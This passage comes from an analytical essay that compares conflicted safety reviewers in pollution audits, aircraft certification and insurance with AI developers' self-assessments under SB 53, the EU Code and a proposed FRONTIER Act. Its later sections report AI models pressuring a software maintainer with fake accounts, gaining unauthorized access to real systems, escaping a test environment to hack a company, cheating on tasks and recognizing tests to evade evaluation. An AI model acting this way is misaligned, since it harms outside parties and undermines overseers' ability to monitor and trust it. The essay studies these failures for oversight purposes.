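3. Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the colleges' readings earned more.

The other plants went on hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also measured a sample of these plants without telling the auditors in advance. The auditors had reported particulates (soot and dust) above the legal limit at 7 percent of the plants, while the colleges found them above it at 59 percent. The auditors had also placed 73 percent of the plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, a range where the colleges found 19 percent. A reading slightly below the limit was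 less likely to attract attention than a very low one, and inventing it cost less than taking a measurement.

Across all pollutants, the plants' own auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limits. The new arrangement cut such false reports by about 80 percent. Some misreporting continued, as auditors still placed 39 percent of plants just under the particulate limit, while the colleges found 14 percent there. Plants under the new arrangement responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations below those of the other plants, and the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, had cut theirs most.

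Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and the same firm reported higher pollution at the plants assigned to it than at those that had hired it. Firms that were willing to understate pollution for a client therefore reported more accurately when the client could no longer dismiss them, and the difference did not come from honest firms volunteering for the new scheme.

The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered, because the researchers introduced them together. They thought the changes depended on one another. Without spot checks, for example, a plant could still bribe a randomly assigned auditor, and without random assignment, an auditor would still profit from a reputation for leniency. They also cautioned that the results might not hold in other industries or countries.

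Gujarat's plants were in much the same position as an insurer that chooses and pays the doctors who review its files. The Third Circuit in *Noga* could not tell how Reliance Standard's vendor picked its doctors or what it paid them. Federal rules on external review of health claims include part of the Gujarat remedy by requiring a self-funded plan to rotate its claims among at least three review organizations. But the plan still chooses and pays those organizations, and the Gujarat experiment gives no reason to be confident that rotation is enough without independent payment or spot checks.

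### Boeing and delegated certification

The U.S. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has a program that lets approved organizations, including some manufacturers, carry out certification work on its behalf, as AviationPros' *Boeing Gets Limited Delegation for 737 MAX and 787 Airworthiness Certificates* explains. Boeing joined the program in 2009. Boeing employees therefore did much of the checking of the 737 MAX's design for the government, while their employer needed the plane approved quickly to compete with Airbus.

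Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had added software that could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. A panel of aviation regulators from several countries reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about the software to assess it independently. The House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the software in a simulator in 2012, with results he considered catastrophic. Boeing employees who were authorized to act for the FAA knew this and did not tell the agency. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if the airline's pilots needed simulator training, which gave Boeing a reason to play down the software.

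Congress kept delegation but tightened the rules for it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, passed in December 2020. The act requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, gives the agency a role in choosing which employees may act for it, and penalizes managers who interfere with them. Like the Labor Department's rule on disability claims, the act is meant to protect individual reviewers from the company's interest but does not remove that interest.

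The FAA had meanwhile taken back part of Boeing's authority, the power to issue the airworthiness certificates that confirm each finished plane is safe to fly. It did so for the 737 MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022, because of production problems. Starting September 29, 2025, Boeing and the agency issued the certificates in alternating weeks (FAA, 2025). In July 2026 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing them for all 737 MAX and 787 planes (FAA, 2026). The agency had seen "comparable production quality findings" in Boeing's weeks and its own, according to American Machinist's *FAA Allowing Boeing to Certify 737s, 787s*.

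This is good evidence that a company with a stake can judge its own product accurately. Boeing and the FAA examined planes from the same production lines over the same months, which removes many other explanations for a difference. But Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing results and that its own authority depended on them, and Gujarat's auditors also reported more accurately when they expected someone to check. The comparison therefore shows only how Boeing behaved under close observation. The alternation has now ended, although FAA inspectors remain in the factories.

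The test also covered only the last step in production. The fault behind the crashes was in the design, so every plane could have passed a final inspection with the dangerous software working as Boeing intended. In January 2024 a panel flew off a nearly new 737 MAX in midair, although an FAA inspector with no stake in the sale had certified the plane. Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, argued that returning the final checks to Boeing would free inspectors to look for defects earlier in production (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). Who makes the final check may matter less than who can see the earlier work.

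### Accurate decisions despite a conflict

Later evidence favored Unum. Examiners randomly sampled claims the company had denied or ended between January 2005 and December 2007, after the settlement took effect. According to the Maine Bureau of Insurance, they found errors in 3 of 100 group claims and none of 50 individual claims. The settlement allowed an error rate of up to 7 percent. Unum was still deciding claims it would have to pay if approved, so the conflict of interest alone evidently did not make accurate decisions impossible.

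The samples were small, and finding no errors in 50 claims is consistent with a true error rate of nearly 6 percent. More importantly, Unum made these decisions under unusual pressure. Regulators had approved its new directors and met with the company every quarter, and it faced a possible fine of $145 million if it failed. The results support the idea in *Glenn* that safeguards can reduce the effect of a conflict, but they are weak evidence about an insurer that faces only the ordinary risk of a lawsuit.

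One team in a company can also judge more accurately than another. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Griffin and Tang of an agency that rated complex bundles of debt. Its internal surveillance team judged these securities more accurately than the business-oriented team that rated them, and the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Separating staff from the company's commercial interests evidently improved their judgment, but that helps outsiders only if the company acts on it.

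In *Glenn*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued that reputation acts as a restraint. Unum's experience gives that argument mixed support. By 2004 the company had faced a class action, television exposés and, according to media reports, almost 3,000 lawsuits, and bad publicity may have helped bring in regulators. Its financial standing suffered less than its reputation. After the settlement, A.M. Best, which rates insurers' finances, took no action on Unum's ratings, though it kept a negative outlook because of the cost of the settlement and other charges.

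Insurers that both decide claims and pay them behave differently from one another. On HealthCare.gov, their denial rates in 2024 ranged from 3 to 36 percent, though some of that range may reflect different customers and billing practices. A good reputation could help the more careful insurers if buyers could identify them. The government collects these figures every year, but according to KFF it has not yet used them to build tools that let consumers compare plans.

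## The legal weight of AI developers' own safety judgments today

People can challenge an insurer's denial in court. But when an AI developer decides that a new model is safe enough to release, usually no court or agency reviews the decision, even though a more cautious one would have cost the company money. Several American states have passed laws on AI safety since 2025, the European Union gained the power to enforce its own rules in August 2026, and members of Congress have introduced a bill. Most of these rules require developers to publish their safety procedures and follow them, but few let anyone else decide whether the procedures are good enough.

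### What developers decide

The laws mainly cover frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Several of these companies had already written what the laws call a frontier AI framework, a published protocol for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Most frameworks rely on thresholds. The company names a dangerous capability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and commits to stronger safeguards for any model that has it. That leaves the company with four judgments to make, and caution has a price in each:

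1. Which thresholds to set. A low threshold brings more models under the costly safeguards, and sooner.
2. Whether a model crosses a threshold. If it does, the company has to build the safeguards and may have to postpone the release.
3. Whether the safeguards are sufficient. More testing takes time, and stricter filters refuse more harmless requests from paying customers.
4. Whether to release the model. Holding it back gives up revenue and lets competitors get ahead.

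A hypothetical developer expects its new model to earn $50 million a week. Its framework requires extra safeguards for a model that gives novices "significant" help with biological weapons. In a test on a harmless substitute task, novices using the model complete 40 percent of the steps, compared with 25 percent for novices with only a search engine. If the company calls that difference significant, it needs eight more weeks to build the safeguards, which postpones $400 million in revenue. The Eleventh Circuit doubted that half a million dollars would sway MetLife, but $400 million could matter to almost any company.

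A developer also has reasons to be careful, since a disaster would bring lawsuits and drive away customers. But other people would suffer most of the harm, while the developer would bear nearly all the cost of the delay.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, gave such frameworks legal force. It covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish and follow a framework that describes how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, test models against them and review their safeguards before a release. The law defines catastrophic risk as, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single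 incident. In that incident, the model must have helped with certain weapons, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded human control.

SB 53 leaves all four judgments to the developer. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation if a company breaks its own framework, but the law sets no standard for a good threshold, and no official approves releases. Developers therefore have more freedom than they would under deferential court review. A court that defers to an insurer can still reverse an unreasonable denial, but SB 53 does not provide for courts to review whether a release was reasonable. People harmed by a model might raise that question in an ordinary negligence suit, but only after the harm.

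A company that must obey its own document has a reason to write it loosely. The hypothetical developer could conclude that a gain of 15 percentage points is not "significant", and the attorney general would struggle to prove that this conclusion violated the framework. In the *Quest Diagnostics* case, words such as "may" in an investment policy helped the committee in a similar way. A developer can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Critics can object, but the law gives them no way to reverse it.

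SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. The exception resembles abuse-of-discretion review, because a developer that misjudges a risk does not violate the prohibition if its statement was reasonable. The exception applies only to what the company tells others about the risk, since the law does not review the decision to release a model.

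New York's RAISE Act nearly let courts review a developer's decision to release a model. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and a court could have applied that test without accepting the developer's thresholds. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after agreeing with legislators to amend it. The amended version takes effect in January 2027 and follows California's approach. In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a bill that contained a similar prohibition and required annual audits.

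*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, shows the same pattern. It compares state bills with international approaches and companies' voluntary frameworks, and finds that the most demanding state bills failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. Following industry practice made these laws easier to pass and cheaper to obey, but it also means that the regulated companies largely wrote their own obligations, much as employers and insurers write the discretionary clauses that lead courts to defer to them.

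### Checking compliance and judging adequacy

Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which requires annual third-party audits starting in 2028. How much an audit adds depends on whether the auditor assesses compliance, meaning whether the company did what its framework promised, or adequacy, meaning whether doing so would keep the risk low enough.

An auditor checking the hypothetical developer's compliance would confirm that the company ran the promised test, recorded the 40 and 25 percent figures correctly, and had the right executives consider the result. The company could pass this audit even if no model would ever reach its threshold. An assessor of adequacy would ask whether a gain of 15 points is dangerous, whether the substitute task was realistic, and whether better prompting would have drawn more help from the model. The final inspections of the 737 MAX had the same limit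 as a compliance audit, because they could not catch a fault in the approved design.

Compliance is much easier to judge than adequacy, because the auditor can compare a text with a set of records. Checking compliance also matters, since the main problem in Gujarat was false reporting. Judging adequacy requires predictions about rare events, on which informed people disagree, and an outsider may know less about the model than its developer does. The case for an outside view is that the outsider does not lose $400 million by being cautious.

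Connecticut's Public Act 26-15 (2026) sets up a pilot program for independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or approves to assess AI developers or their models. An IVO's findings count in some private lawsuits but not in enforcement cases brought by the state. State officials therefore remain free to disagree with an IVO, while a person suing a developer may have to contend with its findings, much as a claimant has to contend with an insurer's outside doctors.

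### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on developers of models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations falls into this category. Developers must evaluate these models and reduce the risks. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out one way to do this. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused and has to show compliance in some other way.

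A company that signs the Code still sets its own risk tiers and decides whether the risk is acceptable. But it must justify the tiers, leave a margin for error, proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable, and send its reasoning to the European Commission's AI Office. It must use qualified independent evaluators as well as its own staff, with two exceptions. One covers a model that is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already passed. The other covers a company that searched early enough, for example through a public call, and found no qualified evaluator, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

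That last requirement works somewhat like *Glenn*, because the lack of an independent check becomes a factor with no fixed weight, but here the developer does the weighing. If the AI Office disagrees, the Commission can demand information, evaluate the model itself or through independent experts, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer's judgment is therefore provisional, although the Commission can overrule it only if it notices a problem and has the staff to investigate.

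### Government testing

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, also test models for dangerous capabilities. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the American institute access to major new models before and after release. Later that year the two institutes jointly conducted pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. They examined the models' skills in biology and hacking, among other things.

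The agreements left the release decision with the companies. A model needs no certificate from either institute before release, whereas a Boeing 737 needs an airworthiness certificate before it may carry passengers. The institutes earn nothing from a release, but they rely on the companies for early access, which gives them a reason to avoid antagonizing a developer.

Their results could serve the same purpose as the examiner's report in *Universal Camera*, as a second opinion on the same evidence from someone who doesn't share the decider's interest. But no American law yet gives a developer's finding less weight when a government tester disagrees with it.

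### The FRONTIER Act

Congress has considered going further than the states. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a broad discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It came soon after the Illinois legislature passed its bill and the White House issued an executive order on AI security, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the draft would have established CAISI by statute and could have preempted the three state frontier laws.

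On July 23 the two representatives and four colleagues introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The House referred it to two committees the same day, and it had not advanced by early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the term ends in early January 2027. A senior OpenAI executive has endorsed its outside reviews (CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). The endorsement is some evidence that a large developer thinks it can bear the cost, though such a company would also gain from one national rule.

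The bill's duties increase with the developer's size, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

| Tier | Size | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Report on each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Publish and follow a framework; yearly audit of compliance |
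| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Ongoing assessment of adequacy by a licensed IVO |

The bill would have a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security set minimum requirements for frameworks, whereas SB 53 sets no such minimums. The bill does not make clear how far the requirements could go, because it still refers to the thresholds "utilized by such developer" and to the developer's own review of whether to deploy a model. The Under Secretary might be able to specify how much help with a biological weapon counts as dangerous, or might only be able to require each company to state its own threshold. Under *Loper Bright*, courts would decide which reading is correct without having to accept the Under Secretary's.

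#### Audits of compliance

Each year, a large developer would have to hire an outside auditor to check whether it had "substantially complied" with its framework. In *Halo*, the Second Circuit rejected a similar standard as a reason to defer to a benefit plan that had broken the claims rules. The standard is less of a concern here because the auditor would also have to describe and explain any material departures from the framework. The auditor would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, though the company could restrict copying and note-taking. The company would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

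Under the bill, the developer and its auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make the auditor's fee depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did before the experiment, so an auditor could still hope that a mild report will bring next year's contract.

#### Assessments of adequacy

For very large developers, an IVO would judge whether the framework, the company's monitoring and its safeguards are good enough. A model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model's benefits are worth $10 billion and the worst accident would cost $1 trillion. If the chance of the accident is one in 10,000, the expected loss is $100 million and the model passes easily, but at one in 50 the expected loss is $20 billion and it fails.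 The result depends on a probability that nobody can measure directly. An IVO would estimate it using the developer's evidence, but could also use its access to the company's systems to seek its own.

Several provisions would make it harder for a developer to influence the result:

- An IVO must show that it is independent of the AI industry before it gets a license.
- It must report at least every six months, and it sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time.
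- Its assessments must cover the risks of models that the company uses internally, as well as those it releases.
- The Under Secretary can order extra assessments, for instance to reproduce earlier findings.

The extra assessments resemble the repeat measurements in Gujarat, which were random and routine, but these assessments happen only if an official orders them.

The Under Secretary's rules must also provide for revoking an IVO's license if models it verified turn out to lack adequate safeguards. An IVO can avoid this by showing that it identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to adopt. This gives an IVO a reason to be strict, which an ordinary auditor who wants to keep a client may lack. The incentive weakens if serious failures are so rare that most lax assessments never come to light. People harmed by a model could sue the IVO only for deaths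 or serious injuries caused by the IVO's willful misconduct.

A negative assessment would not by itself stop a release. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it has done or plans to do about the IVO's recommendations, and the IVO would then give an opinion on whether that is enough. The Under Secretary would decide by regulation when corrective action is mandatory. A favorable assessment would not protect the developer from lawsuits. Under Delaware's SB 21, approval by an independent committee can end a shareholder's case, but the FRONTIER Act has no comparable safe harbor.

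#### Honest mistakes in public reports

The bill would require a developer to publish a report that includes the results of its risk assessments when it releases a model. It would forbid the developer to "knowingly" make an inaccurate statement or convey a false impression in that report, with the same exception as SB 53 for reasonable statements made in good faith.

The word "knowingly" probably protects developers more than the exception does, because a company that knowingly makes a false statement can hardly be acting in good faith. If the hypothetical developer reported, after a careless reading of its own test, that its model gives novices no meaningful help, it would not violate the federal rule as long as it believed this, however unreasonable the belief. Under SB 53, which does not require knowledge, the same statement could be a violation if it was materially misleading. On this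 point the federal bill would protect a developer's self-assessment more than California does.

#### Emergency orders

The bill would allow the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An IVO that finds such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90 days, and both could be renewed. The Secretary would have to give written reasons. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence for the order, but could also choose the hearing officer. Each violation could cost up to $10 million a day.

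A developer could challenge a final order in the federal trial court in Washington, which could set it aside only if it was arbitrary and capricious or otherwise unlawful. Before a final order, courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional claims. The court would defer to the Secretary, who has no financial stake in the model, and the developer's view that the model is safe would be evidence for the Secretary to consider. Under *State Farm*, the court might set aside an order that ignored a strong test result in the developer's favor.

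However, the developer's decision to release would stand unless the Secretary acted, and the Commerce Department also exists to promote American business. The bill would also make such orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The emergency power would not cover a serious risk that was not yet imminent.

#### Effect on state laws

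The sponsors say the bill would set a "uniform national standard" and prevent a patchwork of state rules (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). The June draft would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)), but the July bill sets no end date. It would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that put new substantive obligations on developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. It would probably override California's and New York's framework rules and Illinois's audit rules. State attorneys general could still receive developers' reports and sue to collect the federal penalties.

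Read literally, the provision would not stop a state from prohibiting the release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk, because such a rule is not about disclosure, auditing or reporting. The sponsors' summary supports this reading, since it describes preemption as matched to the functions the bill takes over (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026)). A court might read the provision more broadly, because the bill preserves state laws on the use of AI only if they put no substantive obligations on developers over a model's release. If the narrow reading is right, New York could still enact the rule it gave up in 2025, and its courts would judge the risk of a release for themselves.

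## How reliable developers' safety evaluations have been

Under most laws now in force, regulators learn how dangerous a model is mainly from the company that built it. In 2025 and 2026, several of these companies interpreted their frameworks loosely when a release was near, but some also published findings that embarrassed them or made decisions that slowed them down.

### Loose readings near a release

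The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, compares what AI companies promise in their frameworks with what they do. Gallagher describes its main cases in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

The clearest case concerns Elon Musk's company xAI. In August 2025 it published a framework that ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent. xAI replied that the limit did not apply because it had designed the model for coding. Gallagher thinks the danger of losing control is, if anything, greater for models that act on their own. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent, but the score alone can't show whether that reflects real improvement or training aimed at the test.

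In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's main safety protocol, that rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning behavior its developers did not intend. OpenAI acknowledged deep in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the standard. It argued that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to measure. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

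Google had promised new evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On February 12, 2026, it updated the "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3. The updated mode scored 84.6 percent on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on the older model, and later said it had done further safety tests. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate safety document. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along, but Google has not confirmed this.

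The latest dispute concerns California's SB 53. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework to satisfy the law, promising to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. It then released GPT-5.6 in preview, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). The Midas Project alleges at least three violations. OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complied. It did assess the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it says remains the foundation of its approach, but the Midas Project points out that this framework does not assess loss of control.

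The Midas Project looks for broken promises, so its cases cannot show how often companies kept them. But in each case, the company interpreted its rules in the way that allowed the release.

### Commitments that developers changed

A developer can also change its own safety rules. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to allow the release of a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The previous limit was "medium risk" (Fortune, 2025). Safety experts disagreed about the revision, and some praised OpenAI for publishing it voluntarily.

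Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped that commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the commitment had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", although he did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that the company could not make one-sided commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

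Karnofsky's account is unusually good evidence because it comes from inside the company and describes a motive that outsiders can normally only infer. Karnofsky also defends the change, arguing that evaluators have less reason to avoid finding a dangerous capability if finding one no longer forces the company to stop. But an honest finding then does less to protect anyone.

Developers' safety frameworks have generally become more complete, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) describes them as having "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules about who makes decisions.

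### What outside review turned up

In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. In the worst run, the model tried to slip malicious code into real software and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept the code, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Nobody was harmed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs.

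The incident is only partial evidence that Anthropic's own testing had failed. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and left its usual cyber safeguards off, so the model had an opportunity it would not have had in a sealed test.

Anthropic's review of its own cyber tests is a clearer example of an internal check falling short. In July the company searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems. In August, while collecting transcripts for a review by the outside evaluator METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case from January. This led Anthropic to widen the search to about 481 million transcripts. It had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found no other cases as serious (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity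 incidents*, 2026).

Outside testers at the UK's AI Security Institute have also defeated the safeguards of every system they had tested by the time of the institute's first public trends report. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time they needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. This is good evidence both that developers had improved their safeguards and that the safeguards could still fail.

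### Findings that developers published against their interest

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a contained test environment, exploited security weaknesses to reach the internet, and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the state the next month to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed. The disclosure counts in OpenAI's favor, but less so because Hugging Face could have made the hack public itself.

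OpenAI also gave GPT-6 Astra the highest cyber rating in its Preparedness Framework, "critical", which means a model can carry out advanced cyberattacks by itself. A company determined to understate risk would have looked for a reason to rate it lower. But the rating did not prevent the release, so it had smaller consequences for OpenAI than such a finding would have had for Anthropic under its original policy.

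Anthropic's fourth incident is stronger evidence of candor, because the company found it in its own records and could have kept quiet. But the developer still selects what the public sees. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of the company's long safety reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

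### Anthropic's delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from developing more capable models to alignment and related work (Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

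The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week delay would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of that time (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the group's model slightly understates the effect, and the group favors a much longer pause. He expected more from Anthropic's experimental rule of waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research. He estimated that if the company kept to that rule throughout the period of fastest progress, the full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later.

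Lifland's estimate measures the benefit to the public, which can be small even when the company loses a lot. Anthropic may still have lost a good part of its lead through the delay, so the delay remains evidence that a developer will sometimes act against its commercial interest. But caution also helps Anthropic commercially to some extent. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many recruits joined because of the company's responsible practices. Mowshowitz (2026) judges in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its short-term disadvantage and sometimes does not.

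### Models that recognize a test

Some problems with safety evaluations would remain even if the evaluator had no stake in the result. A safety test is informative only if the model behaves in the test as it would in use, and newer models often detect that they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers also use monitors, typically other AI models that review what a model does, because they cannot yet guarantee that it will always behave as intended. AISI's technical report on the same work, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

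Anthropic tried to measure how often recognizing a test affects what a model does. Its investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity, and another model scored each audit transcript for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. Clear signs appeared in 43 percent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company published almost nothing about whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a reader can't tell how far to discount a good result.

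AISI and Anthropic ran into the same difficulty after the hacking incident. They agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they had tested, but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two candidate explanations were better training and better recognition of tests. Better recognition of tests would be alarming, but it would produce the same clean test result as better training.

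Evaluators can also be too quick to excuse bad behavior because a model believed it was in a test. AISI researchers recreated the incident in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, saw similar results in other companies' models and advise evaluators to treat such behavior as important evidence even when the model reasons that nothing is real.

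### Abilities that outgrow the measurements

METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. In METR's original chart, the time horizon doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, tasks four times as long as today's best model's time horizon would be within reach in about eight months. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the chart with tasks that would take people far longer, and concluded that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

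Longer tasks are also harder to calibrate. METR sets each task's difficulty by how long skilled people take to finish it, so longer tasks take more of their time. For some tasks no human succeeded, so METR had to estimate the time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons and found that a systematic error in the human times could shift a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way. A model measured at 10 hours might have a true horizon of about 4 to 23 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The trend is therefore more trustworthy than any single measurement, but frameworks usually tie their safeguards to a single measurement.

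Work with no checkable answer is even harder to measure. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. That result depended on expert opinion, which takes longer to get and is easier to dispute than the score from an automated test.

### Errors of interest and errors of immature science

An independent evaluator can remove errors that come from the developer's stake in the result, but not errors that arise because nobody knows how to run the test well. To tell the two kinds of error apart, it helps to ask whether better science would have prevented the error, and whether a disinterested evaluator with the same evidence would have avoided it.

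| Episode | Better science? | A disinterested evaluator? |
|---|---|---|
| xAI releases a coding model above its own limit | No, the score was clear | Yes, with power to enforce the limit |
| OpenAI publishes no risk tiers | Only for assigning them accurately | Yes |
| OpenAI ties safeguards to an ability it cannot measure | Yes, in part | In part, by applying the safeguards anyway |
| Anthropic's search misses a fourth incident | Yes, in part | Perhaps, by searching separately |
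| Hacking tests reach real systems | In part; better set-up would also help | No |
| Nobody knows how test recognition affects results | Yes | No |

The hacking tests are the best evidence that an evaluator's independence is not enough to make its evaluations reliable. UK AISI has no stake in selling Claude, yet its exercise still reached real people. One outside partner built all four of the tests in which Claude gained unauthorized access to real systems, and a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. AISI has also said that it accidentally gave a model an impossible cyber task. The model tried to cheat, and ran code on an outside service in an attempt to get into AISI's systems. AISI treats its count of such cheating as a minimum, because its monitor may miss some.

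If a developer's errors all make its model look safer than it is, that is weaker evidence of bias than it seems. Self-interest should push findings in that direction, but the same errors can also come from a model that behaves well because it recognizes a test, which would affect any evaluator's findings, including a government's.

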